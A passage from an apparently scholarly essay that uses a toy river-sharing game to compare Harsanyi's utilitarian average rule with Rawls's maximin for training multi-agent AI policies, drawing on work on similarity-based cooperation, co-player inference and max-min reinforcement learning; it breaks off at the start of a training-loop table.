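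The model can also describe existing agents. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) estimates k, self-interest and aversion to inequality from the choices of language-model agents, and uses the same model to fine-tune them.

### Agents that can see how similar they are

Homo moralis assumes that the other player may make the same choice, and loses out if the other player chooses differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) replaces this assumption with a prediction. Its idealized agents predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. This lets them reason about others that run similar algorithms and cooperate where ordinary agents can't.

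Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, propose a setup that is easier to build. Two people each submit a policy for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each policy receives one noisy measure of how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by G.

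Suppose G is 3 and each policy cooperates if the measured difference is at or below its threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each person gets 3. If one person lowers their threshold to 0.75, the measured difference rises by 0.25 for both policies. That person gains 0.5 because their own policy now defects half the time, but loses 0.75 because the other policy defects a quarter of the time, and so ends up with 2.75 instead of 3.

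The choice between take and split before the draw is the same game with G = 2, because choosing split lowers a copy's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other copy's by 1. With this kind of noise, 2 is the lowest G at which cooperation can last, and it barely does, because a copy that takes slightly more often gains exactly as much as it loses. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, the results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that the copies choose split at most half the time in equilibrium. Always taking is an equilibrium in either case.

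They also prove that a suitably chosen measure of difference can make an equilibrium of any outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, such as one player always cooperating while the other does so two times in three. A second theorem excludes the lopsided ones for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff. It assumes that the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and gives little information when it is high. Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium where switching to another equilibrium couldn't help one player without hurting the other. The river game before the draw is such a game, but only the copies' expected payoffs are equal, and under split whoever ends up downstream still gets 3.

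Ordinary learning rarely finds these equilibria, because a policy that cooperates only with similar policies has no advantage until it meets one. The pretraining method, *Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random*, trains each policy on the sum of its payoffs against an exact copy and against a randomly generated policy. The two policies then take turns training against each other, each to improve its own payoff. The experiments used a harder version of the dilemma, in which a policy cooperates by approximating a complicated function. Each policy receives −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect.

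Without pretraining, the players generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. With pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

Pretraining partly has the same effect as the mean-return update. When a policy plays an exact copy of itself in a symmetric game, its own payoff equals the average payoff, and a change to the policy changes both players. Up to a factor of 2, the pretraining objective is that of homo moralis with k = 1/2 and a random opponent. Only the second phase relies on self-interest alone, and the policies became less cooperative during that phase. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that practice against random policies may not teach an agent to recognize a trained opponent that is uncooperative.

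### Agents whose behaviour depends on each other's parameters

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies agents that have full access to each other's parameters. In the simplest model, each agent has a single parameter. An agent's probability of cooperating rises with its own parameter plus γ times the other agent's, where γ is the *coupling*. If an agent raises its own parameter, both agents become more likely to cooperate, and the other agent's probability rises γ times as much at first.

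A selfish learner that starts where both agents cooperate half the time will move towards cooperation if γ exceeds

(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for the defector's victim. For the earlier prisoner's dilemma this threshold is 3/7. For take and split before the draw, where T is 6.5, R is 6, P is 5.5 and S is 5, it is 1/2. At the same starting point, homo moralis would need a k above exactly these values. The coupling does the work of k, and it makes the supposition partly true, since the other agent really does change.

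Two copies with shared weights have a coupling of 1 in this sense, because every change to the weights applies equally to both. The own-return update ignores the effect that an agent's parameter has on its own payoff through the other agent's behaviour. The learners of Todorov and colleagues account for this effect.

In simulations of four standard games, agents switched to cooperation close to the predicted threshold. But the threshold determines only the initial direction of learning, and in one case in the paper with weaker coupling, no stable cooperation results. In another experiment, the agents had to learn the coupling through a small neural network. They reached high payoffs when the coupling started above the threshold, but not reliably when it started at zero. So someone still has to build in the coupling that makes selfish agents cooperate. The model also assumes two agents in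 symmetric positions that can read each other completely.

### Agents that work out whom they are playing

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) do not build in such a link. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, and each learns only from its own payoffs. The agents are sequence models that choose each move based on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed program whose chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has.

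Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other under each of two learning algorithms. They ended up defecting when the experimenters removed the fixed programs and trained them only against another learner, and also when the experimenters kept the mixture but told each agent at the start whom it was facing.

Weis and colleagues explain this in steps. An agent that meets many unknown opponents learns to infer each one's strategy during an episode and adapt to it. That makes it open to extortion, in which an opponent uses rewards and punishments to make it cooperate more than the opponent does in return. When they froze the weights of one such agent and trained a second agent against it, the second learned to exploit it. They then set two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change until both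 cooperated.

An agent never needs to learn to adapt if its opponents don't vary or if it knows which one it is facing, and other players can't put pressure on an agent that doesn't adapt. The cooperation in this experiment therefore does not seem to come from similarity between the players or from concern for each other.

### Dissimilar and powerless partners

A veil of ignorance is meant to protect whoever turns out to hold a position. But if the downstream farm goes to a program written by somebody else, a policy that cooperates only with similar policies will take instead of cooperating. Better training can't simply remove this selectivity, because the cooperation depends on it. If one person submitted a policy that cooperated with everybody, the other person would do best to submit one that always defects.

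Alger and Weibull similarly conclude that if people can see which group a stranger belongs to, and new moral attitudes arise within single groups, evolution favours some morality within each group and none between groups. The parties behind Rawls's veil don't know which group they belong to, so they could not agree to such a rule to benefit their own group.

Mutual pressure fails when one side has no power. The downstream farmer has no move, so if the two copies keep the same farms for all 100 rounds, the upstream copy can take every time without facing retaliation. If the program reassigns the farms by lottery before every round, either copy can retaliate once it is upstream. How often the lottery is held therefore matters a great deal to self-interested copies, although it doesn't change each option's average payoff. Even frequent lotteries don't help anyone who is affected by the river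 but never gets a farm.

Even at k = 1, homo moralis, then called homo kantiensis, can leave the other player worse off than an egoist would. Alger and Weibull describe a game in which two players earn something only if they choose different actions: 2 for the one who chooses the first action and 1 for the one who chooses the second. In a country where everybody chooses the first, a selfish visitor chooses the second and the host gets 2. Homo kantiensis tosses a coin, because that would be best if the host were a copy doing the same, but the host still chooses the first action and gets only 1 on average.

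### Binmore's defence of self-interest

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks a fairness norm can last only if people have self-interested reasons to follow it. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007), he traces Rawls's original position to food-sharing. Two foragers who don't know which of them will be lucky tomorrow have reason to agree on how the lucky one will share. In Binmore's view, people first made such bargains within families. They then extended them to strangers, and so learned to imagine being somebody else as well as being unlucky themselves. They now use this ability to settle small everyday questions, such as who goes through a door first.

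In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) argues that only equilibria can last without an outside enforcer, and that fairness is "a means of balancing power" and not a substitute for it. He accuses Harsanyi and Rawls of inventing enforcers, which Harsanyi called moral commitment and Rawls called natural duty. His example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two people behind a veil would agree to cooperate, but once they left it, each would do better to cheat. He dismisses the Kantian reply that rational people would cooperate anyway. His criticism doesn't apply to the people in Oesterheld's model because they play a different game, in which a policy that defects more also makes the other policy defect more.

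Binmore's own remedy is repetition. Suppose a lottery reassigns the farms each round, and both copies split until one takes, after which both always take. An upstream copy that takes gains 1 now and loses 0.5 on average in each later round, so split holds as long as the copies expect more than two further rounds. Steady sharing can't hold, because it gives each copy 5 per round, while a copy that always takes averages at least 5.5 whatever the other does. If the farms never change hands, the upstream copy can secure 10 every round, so only take can last.

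Binmore concludes that bargaining in the original position leads to utilitarian results if an outsider can enforce the deal, and to egalitarian results if nobody can. His egalitarian rule divides the gains over the existing arrangement in proportion to "social indices", which express how much each person's gains count in a given culture. With equal indices and farms that change hands every round, the two results are the same, because 6 each per round gives both the highest total and the highest equal payoff. With fixed farms, an enforcer could impose split, but without one there is no gain to divide, because no option gives both farmers more than take does.

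The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, doubts that people use the original position. Drivers at a crossroads give way to whoever arrived first because they expect others to do so, and they can think a breach unfair without imagining a bargain. Binmore agrees that such norms develop gradually but insists that Rawls and Harsanyi found something real about fairness in particular. His best evidence is that hunter-gatherer societies in very different places share food on markedly equal terms. This fits his theory, but also a simpler convention of equal sharing.

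A more damaging objection concerns the social indices. Ślepowroński points out in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* that they bring people's relative power into the original position, so very unequal outcomes can count as fair. He reproduces an example from Binmore in which Adam and Eve choose among ten meeting places and get 4 and 2 if they fail to meet. With equal indices, the egalitarian choice gives Adam 28 and Eve 26, a gain of 24 each. Hard bargaining between equally skilled negotiators would give them 34 and 22. Binmore expects social evolution to adjust the indices until the fair outcome matches the bargained one. In this example, Adam's index would become one and a half times Eve's, and her fair share would fall from 26 to 22.

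Binmore gives a good reason to expect an impartial rule to break down where nobody can enforce it, but the norm that replaces it may be fair only by the standards of those with power. How much this matters for trained agents depends on who controls them. A builder who sets the weights of every copy is an outside enforcer and can train on the average payoff. Two companies whose agents meet in a market have no outside enforcer unless the law provides one, and their agents may be able to rely only on similarity or the threat of retaliation.

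## Choosing between the average and the worst-off role

A builder who sets every copy's weights can impose split, which has the highest average payoff, or share, which has the highest payoff for the worst-off role. Harsanyi and Rawls both expected a rational chooser behind a veil to settle this kind of question, but they reached opposite answers, mainly because they disagreed about what the chooser knows and how much the chooser could lose.

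### Harsanyi's premises

Mongin (2001) notes in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that Harsanyi first made his argument in two pages of his 1953 paper, without symbols, and that the restatement in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) is also very terse. Harsanyi only wrote the argument out formally in 1977. It needs four premises: equal chances, expected utility, acceptance of each person's own tastes, and comparability between people.

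Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, bases the premise of equal chances on a view about what makes a judgement moral. In his example, a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because he would be at best a minor official under socialism is expressing only a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose as though he had the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n people in the society. Harsanyi gives two reasons for making the chances equal. A chooser with no information has no grounds for thinking one place more likely than another, and morality requires giving everyone's interests the same weight.

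The moral reason for giving people equal weight is the better one. Mongin objects that ignorance doesn't imply equal chances, since ignorant observers might hold different probabilities and would then weight people differently. Treating equal weight as a moral requirement avoids this problem, but then the veil no longer explains why people count equally.

Expected utility theory turns preferences into numbers. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains this with fruit, but the example here uses money. The worst outcome, 1 unit of money, has a utility of 0, and the best, 10 units, has a utility of 1. If someone is indifferent between 5 units for certain and a gamble that pays 10 units with probability 0.6 and 1 unit otherwise, then 5 units have a utility of 0.6 for that person. If preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, the utility of any gamble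 is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

Acceptance means that the observer judges each place by the tastes of the person who holds it. For example, to decide whether a student dormitory should serve a lot of fish, the observer has to ask whether the students like fish. In Vickrey's earlier version, the observer imagined having other people's incomes but kept his own tastes. Mongin shows that the argument then works only if everyone has the same attitude to risk.

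Acceptance also restricts the observer's numbers. An observer who was certain to become Ann would have to rank every gamble as Ann does. The observer's utility for being Ann must therefore be Ann's own utility multiplied by some positive number and shifted by a constant. Write a₁ and b₁ for these two numbers in the first person's case, and so on. With equal chances, the observer's utility for an arrangement x is

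(1/n) · [a₁u₁(x) + b₁ + a₂u₂(x) + b₂ + … + aₙuₙ(x) + bₙ].

The b terms are the same under every arrangement, so they don't affect which one is best. The remaining terms form a weighted average of people's utilities. If utilities are comparable, meaning that one can say how much a unit of Ann's utility matters compared with a unit of Bob's, one can measure them on a common scale and set every a to 1, which gives the average rule.

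In the river game, the comparison can be rough, because Split stays best as long as a unit of downstream payoff is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of upstream payoff. This matches the range of role weights found earlier.

Harsanyi defended comparing different people's utilities by arguing that the same basic psychological laws govern everybody's preferences. If I had your biological inheritance and your life history, I would presumably have your utility function too, so comparing my utility with yours means comparing two lives that I might have had. Harsanyi admits that such comparisons are often mistaken, but people make them whenever they decide which friend most needs their time. Mongin thinks that even this account yields only a weighted sum of utilities, because shared psychological laws don't imply that each person's utility should have the same weight.

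The 1955 paper also contains an argument that needs no veil. It assumes that moral judgements and each person's own judgements all follow expected utility theory, and that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show step by step that moral value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Someone who distrusts the impartial observer must still reject one of these assumptions to avoid that conclusion.

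### Rawls's case for securing the minimum

Rawls wrote that maximin "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His example is a choice between a gamble that pays either 0 or 100 and one that pays either 0.01 or 1. Maximin selects the second because its worst outcome, 0.01, is more than 0. That choice is absurd unless one needs the 0.01 to stay alive.

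Rawls thought the parties who choose principles of justice are in something like that desperate position. He argued that maximin is rational if the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, finds the best guaranteed minimum acceptable and cares relatively little about getting more, and if every other option might have an intolerable outcome. The parties don't know their chances of belonging to any group. Rawls's two principles guarantee them basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income. The principle of average utility guarantees none of these, since it permits any sacrifice that produces a large enough gain for others.

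Religious freedom is his most persuasive example. A person with serious convictions would not risk the right to live by them for a chance at a higher income. Anyone behind the veil might turn out to have such convictions, and the choice is final, so no one could later make up for a bad result.

Rawls later said that this argument depended only slightly on the probabilities being unknown. That makes the argument harder to dismiss in a game with random roles, where the probabilities are known. If one role is intolerable, a known even chance of getting it may still be an unacceptable risk.

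He also argued from what he called the strains of commitment. The parties must be able to keep their agreement willingly after they learn their places. People who ended up badly off so that others could be even more comfortable would find this very hard. In the river game, the farmer who gets 3 under split has to accept that the neighbour gets 9. The upstream farmer gets 4 less under share than under split, but still has as much as anyone else.

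All this concerns what Rawls called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economic system. The parties compare shares of primary goods over a whole life, not single payoffs. Because the liberties have priority, a society may not trade them away for prosperity, even that of its poorest members. Rawls's rule about economic inequalities, the *difference principle*, applies only once the liberties and opportunities are secure. Maximin is therefore only part of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument from maximin mainly supports the liberties and opportunities. Rawls needed further arguments to show that the parties should prefer the difference principle to maximizing average utility in a society that already guarantees liberties, opportunities and a social minimum.

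Whether Rawls's reasoning favours share depends on how much a farm needs as well as on the payoffs. Suppose a farm fails if it gets less than 4. Then both farms survive only under share, so a farmer behind the veil has good reason to insist on it. If a farm needs only 2, both also survive under split, which has the higher average, and the fear of an intolerable outcome is no longer a reason to reject split.

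### Harsanyi's attack on maximin

Harsanyi gives the example of someone in New York who must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which they can take only if they fly out the next day. The worst possible result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so someone who follows maximin must take the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. They could also never cross a street, because a car might kill them.

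He says the underlying fault is that maximin lacks continuity. In expected utility theory, someone who prefers an excellent job to a poor one, and a poor job to death, would accept some small enough chance of death to get the excellent job. Under maximin, they would have to choose the poor job however small the chance of death was.

Harsanyi's moral examples have the same form. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi takes the difference principle to require treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, but he and most people would treat the otherwise healthy patient, who would gain more.

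If share paid each farm 3.01 instead of 5 in the river game, the worst-off rule would still rank it above split. The upstream farm would get 5.99 less than under split, and the downstream farm would get 0.01 more.

Rawls defended giving priority to the worst-off partly on the Kantian ground that sacrificing one person's interests because others gain more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi finds this argument forced, since giving the medicine to someone else doesn't use the cancer patient's body or property. He adds that if putting a large need ahead of a small one treats the person with the small need as a means, then putting the small need first must wrong the person with the large need even more.

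Harsanyi argues that nobody can really avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if that candidate loses. Your choice shows whether you act as though the candidate's chance is at least one half or at most one half, even if you never thought of a number. In the same way, he says, a follower of maximin acts as though the worst place were almost certain. The river game requires a less extreme probability. Someone who wants only the highest expected payoff will choose share if the chance of being downstream is above 2/3. But as the gain to the worst-off farm shrinks towards 0.01, the probability needed to justify share approaches 1.

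Rawls replied in 1974 that the medical examples were irrelevant because "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society and not for how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a government must decide whether to spend scarce medical resources on those who would benefit most or on those who are most hopelessly ill, and that this decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

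Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't make such a difference, but Rawls's restriction was also about what is distributed and to whom. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Rawls's chooser imagines taking the place of representatives of social classes, not of particular individuals. A wealthy cancer patient isn't among the least advantaged in his sense, so the difference principle doesn't obviously require giving that patient the medicine. The version with 3.01 is harder to answer because it concerns how income is distributed between two positions. Rawls would have to argue either that a well-run society will never face such a choice or that a tiny gain to the poorest justifies a huge loss to everyone else.

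Both sides have difficulty deciding how much people should save for later generations. Technology will probably make our descendants richer than we are, so the difference principle would forbid saving on their behalf. Rawls avoided this with a separate principle, under which each generation saves at the rate it could rationally expect of earlier ones. Harsanyi considered this an ad hoc fix. Utilitarians have the opposite problem. The philosopher Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 that utilitarianism can require people to save much more than half of national income. Harsanyi thought Ramsey greatly overestimated how much rich descendants would gain from even more wealth.

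### Risk aversion in the river game

If the payoffs are money, the average rule can also select share. An extra unit usually matters more to a poor farmer than to a rich one, and an observer who averages utilities takes this into account.

A standard formula for the utility of an amount of money m is

u(m) = m^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln m when γ = 1.

γ is the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*. At γ = 0, only the expected amount of money matters. Someone with γ = 1 is indifferent to a gamble that is equally likely to double or halve their money, and a higher γ means more caution. In this formula γ doesn't depend on wealth, so a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their money is the same however much they have.

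The table gives the certain amount that an observer would value as highly as an even chance of being either farmer.

| γ | Take | Split | Share | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 5 | Split |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 5.60 | 5 | Split |
| 1 | 3.16 | 5.20 | 5 | Split |
| 1.26 | 2.67 | 5.00 | 5 | Split and share about equal |
| 2 | 1.82 | 4.50 | 5 | Share |
| 5 | 1.19 | 3.56 | 5 | Share |

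Share overtakes split at a coefficient of about 1.26. Someone with that coefficient is fairly moderately cautious. They would accept an even chance of doubling their money or losing 44% of it, but would refuse if the possible loss were half. As γ grows without limit, the values approach the lowest payoffs of 1, 3 and 5, so the worst-off rule is the limit of the average rule as risk aversion increases.

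A program that plays share may therefore be following either rule. The version in which share gives each farm 3.01 would help distinguish the two. With γ = 2, split is worth 4.50 and the average rule selects it, while the worst-off rule still selects share.

To train a program on this kind of average, a builder has to apply the formula to each farm's payoff before averaging. Applying it afterwards doesn't change which option is chosen, because the option with the highest average also has the highest logarithm or square root of that average. A reinforcement learner that only maximizes expected reward adds no risk aversion of its own, so if the reward is money, it will behave as though γ were 0.

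Critics often accuse Rawls of simply assuming that his parties are very risk-averse. He denied this because the parties don't know their own attitudes to risk. He compared their caution to buying insurance, which people do without being timid by nature. Even someone who loves gambling has reason to protect basic liberties, because a repressive society might not let them gamble.

### Whether gambles measure welfare

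Rawls also objected to basing justice on utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles. He argued that these utilities express attitudes to risk, and that a taste for gambling has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the choices show how much people care about what they might win or lose. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the best explanation is that winning $1,000 would be extremely important to them and losing $5 would matter very little.

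The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a more precise version of the objection. Even if Harsanyi has proved that one should add up these utilities, utilitarians want to add up welfare, which may not be the same thing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by supposing that utility is the square root of welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is only about 3.2. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when welfare is equal. Adding up such utilities therefore leads to *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it.

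The calculation in the previous table can thus support two different moral theories. If the payoffs are money and γ is 2, a utilitarian can choose share because money is worth more to the poorer farmer. If the payoffs already measure welfare, a utilitarian must choose split, and an observer who still chooses share is a prioritarian. Harsanyi's argument leads to utilitarianism only if people should be neutral towards risks to their own welfare, so that an even chance of doubling it or losing it all is just as good as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending neutrality on the grounds that an impartial ranking in Harsanyi's framework needs a single attitude to risks in welfare for everybody, and neutrality is the least arbitrary one. Still, few people would want to take such a gamble with their whole welfare.

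In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether welfare had a definite scale before decision theory. We can tell that one box is larger than another by checking which fits through a door, but "twice as large" could refer to volume or side length. Greaves thinks "twice as well off" was similarly vague, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles. On this view, the dispute with Sen and Weymark is mostly about words.

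This is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities. It doesn't help much with choosing between split and share, because there are other ways to make welfare precise. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in one condition are as good as a single year in another. Different methods may give different numbers for the same life, and that may change which option has the best average.

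In Harsanyi's argument, the observer faces a lottery over who to be and then, perhaps, a lottery over what happens to that person. Grant and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, find another hidden assumption, that the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of lottery. Without it, similar axioms lead to a more general formula, which lets the observer consider differences in people's attitudes to risk and whether the procedure is fair. Adding the assumption back gives utilitarianism again.

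### Positions between the two rules

The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts Harsanyi's equal chances but not his expected utility theory. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she argues that everyone's interests matter, but those of the relatively worse off matter more. Her argument rests on her theory of risk, in which a cautious person gives the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. This differs from a high γ, which changes the utility of money and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

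For two equally likely places, her formula comes to

lower payoff + r × (higher payoff − lower payoff),

where r is the weight of the better place. At r = 1/2 this is the average rule, and at r = 0 it is the worst-off rule. A cautious chooser might square the probability of the better place, which makes r = 1/4. Take is then worth 3.25, split 4.5 and share 5. These are the same values as in the earlier calculation with a role weight of 1/4 on the upstream farm, but here the weight depends on who is doing better. If an option paid 3 upstream and 9 downstream, it would be the upstream payoff that received a weight of 3/4.

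In this game share wins whenever r is below 1/3, so Buchak's position can lead to the same choice as Rawls's without giving the worst-off farmer absolute priority. If share were worth only 3.01, r would have to be almost 0 for share to win. That seems an advantage over maximin, although the formula doesn't determine how cautious the chooser should be.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies on Rawls's behalf that the parties can't assume equal chances. Weithman argues that Rawls's original position expresses moral ideals that go beyond impartiality, and that those ideals rule out giving the parties the information they would need to assume equal chances. If so, Buchak's theory may suit some questions of distribution, but not the one Rawls asked.

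Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts Rawls's assumption that the parties can't assign probabilities to who they will be. He argues that they would still reject the difference principle, because in some cases they can tell, without knowing who they are, that adopting it is in nobody's interest.

Such a case might arise in the river game if the chooser will be copy A or copy B and can't put a probability on either, but a fair lot will later assign the farms. Either copy's expected payoff is 6 from split and 5 from share. If the payoffs are already utilities, split is the better prospect for both copies. The worst-off rule still selects share when applied to the payoffs after the draw. It selects split, as the average rule does, when applied to the copies' expected payoffs before the draw, because a fair lot gives both copies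 the same prospects.

Gustafsson's opponents deny that he has refuted Rawls. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, by Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), objects that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by extending the standards of individual rationality to collective choices. *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021) argues that his few contrived examples do not establish his conclusion. The first objection also applies to the river illustration, where one can fairly ask why a good prospect before the draw should settle the complaint of the farmer who ends up with 3.

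### Changing one farmer's scale

Both rules depend on how the two farmers' payoffs compare, and that comparison changes if the designer multiplies one farm's payoffs by three. This might happen if the program recorded one harvest in sacks and the other in larger crates.

| Farm rescaled | Option | Upstream | Downstream | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Take | 30 | 1 | 15.5 | 1 |
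| Upstream | Split | 27 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Upstream | Share | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Downstream | Take | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Downstream | Split | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Downstream | Share | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Tripling one farmer's payoffs doesn't change how either farmer ranks the options, but it can change which option is best under each rule. Tripling the upstream farmer's payoffs makes take best under the average rule, while share remains best under the worst-off rule. Tripling the downstream farmer's payoffs instead makes share best under the average rule and split best under the worst-off rule, the reverse of the original result.

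Under the average rule, tripling a farm's payoffs has the same effect as being three times as likely to draw it. A builder can shift the weights by accident, because training programs sometimes rescale payoffs to make learning steadier. Dividing each farm's payoffs by their range, which is 5 upstream and 4 downstream, gives the upstream farm a weight of 4/9 instead of 1/2. Split is still best here, but in another game rescaling could change which option is best.

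Adding a constant to one role's payoffs can change which option the worst-off rule selects, but not which option the average rule selects. If the downstream farmer also had 10 units from another source, the lowest payoffs would be 10 for take, 9 for split and 5 for share, so the worst-off rule would select take. The average rule would still select split, because every average would rise by 5. Applying the average rule requires knowing how one farmer's gains compare with the other's losses, while applying the worst-off rule requires knowing which farmer is worse off.

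Arrow was once among the economists who doubted that comparing utility between people was meaningful. He wrote in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another (quoted in Manski 2025, *What is the general Welfare?*). Manski observes that economists who study public policy commonly assume they can compare and add utilities. Rawls avoids some of the difficulty by comparing primary goods, since one can check who has the lower income without measuring anyone's happiness. Harsanyi granted that the worst-off rule depends less on detailed comparisons of utility, and thought this made it a useful approximation in studies of taxation.

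### What drawing roles at random supplies

A fair draw makes each role equally likely, an assumption Harsanyi had to argue for. *Original position arguments* follows decision theorists in separating choice under risk, where the probabilities are known, from choice under ignorance, where they are not. A policy that trains on thousands of fair draws is making a choice under risk, because the probabilities shape its average reward even if no one gives them to it.

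The designer supplies the common scale by writing every role's payoff in the same units of reward, although this only stipulates how to compare people. Acceptance is also easy to arrange, since a policy need not have tastes of its own to set aside when it receives the downstream payoff. The learning algorithm supplies expected utility by maximizing an average over episodes. With the mean-return update, all of Harsanyi's premises hold and training favours split.

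Self-play lacks much of what Rawls's parties face. They choose once and for life, whereas a policy that does badly downstream in one episode may be upstream in the next, and its builder can retrain it. No outcome in the river game is intolerable unless the designer makes it so. The strains of commitment don't affect a copy with fixed weights, which will carry out the split however little it receives. Rawls's priority of liberty is also hard to express in a single reward number. If liberty and income both add to the reward, enough income will outweigh any given loss of liberty, unless the designer treats liberty as a separate constraint.

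Random roles therefore put the learner much closer to Harsanyi's observer than to Rawls's parties. This doesn't make the average the right rule for people who will live with the result. The policy averages 6 over many episodes of split, but a farmer who always lives downstream gets 3 every time. Rawls's questions about what such a person can tolerate and willingly accept still apply.

Rawls described maximin as choosing a society as if an enemy would assign one's place in it. A fair random draw assigns roles regardless of how they turn out. If a builder wants the agent to share without changing the payoffs, training has to replace the random draw with something closer to the enemy's choice.

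## Training for the worst-off role or for a guaranteed floor

A builder can train for the worst-off role by replacing the fair draw with an adversary, a second learner that sets the role weights to minimize the policy's score. A fair draw gives every role the same weight, so the mean-return update maximizes the average payoff and the policy learns to split. Against an adversary, the policy can raise its score only by raising the lowest payoff, so it learns to share.

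### Why an adversary leads to the worst-off rule

Let J₁, …, Jₙ be the expected returns of the n roles under some policy. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the role weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The policy's score is w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ. A weighted average is never lower than the lowest number in it, and it equals that number when the lowest has all the weight. So the lowest score that the adversary can impose is

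min over w of (w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ) = min(J₁, …, Jₙ).

If the policy plays "take", the adversary puts all the weight on the downstream role and the score is 1. If the policy plays "split", the adversary does the same and the score is 3. If the policy plays "share", the score is 5 whatever the weights, so "share" is the policy's best choice.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the result is the same if the adversary has to choose first, so the score in the river game is again 5. As the earlier calculation with role weights showed, share is the policy's best option at any upstream weight up to a third. Above a third, the policy goes back to split and the downstream payoff drops to 3, so the adversary gains by lowering the upstream weight again.

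At exactly 1/3, split and share both score 5, although split leaves the downstream farm with 3. Finding the right weights therefore doesn't always determine the policy. Park and colleagues give an example with two goals and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The adversary's best weights are one half each, which makes the first two actions tie at 1.5. Always taking one of these actions leaves one goal with nothing, but choosing between them with equal probability gives each goal 1.5 on average.

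If the two goals were two people, the coin would give them equal prospects before each flip but would still leave one of them with nothing each time. The third action gives both of them 1 every time. The worst-off rule can therefore select different policies depending on whether the builder applies it to expected returns or to the payoffs of each episode. In the river game it selects share either way, because no option or mixture gives the downstream farm more than 5.

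### The training loop

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, turn this contest into a practical algorithm. A simplified version for roles repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and average the returns separately for each role.
2. Multiply each role's weight by e^(−λJ), where J is that role's average return and λ is a small step size.
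3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Roles with low returns now have more weight than before.
4. Update the policy as in the mean-return update, but multiply each action's direction by the weighted return w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ instead of the plain average.

The policy has to learn faster than the weights change. The table shows the river game with λ = 0.1, assuming that the policy finds its best option in every round.

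| Round | Upstream weight | Policy plays | Upstream return | Downstream return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Split | 9 | 3 |
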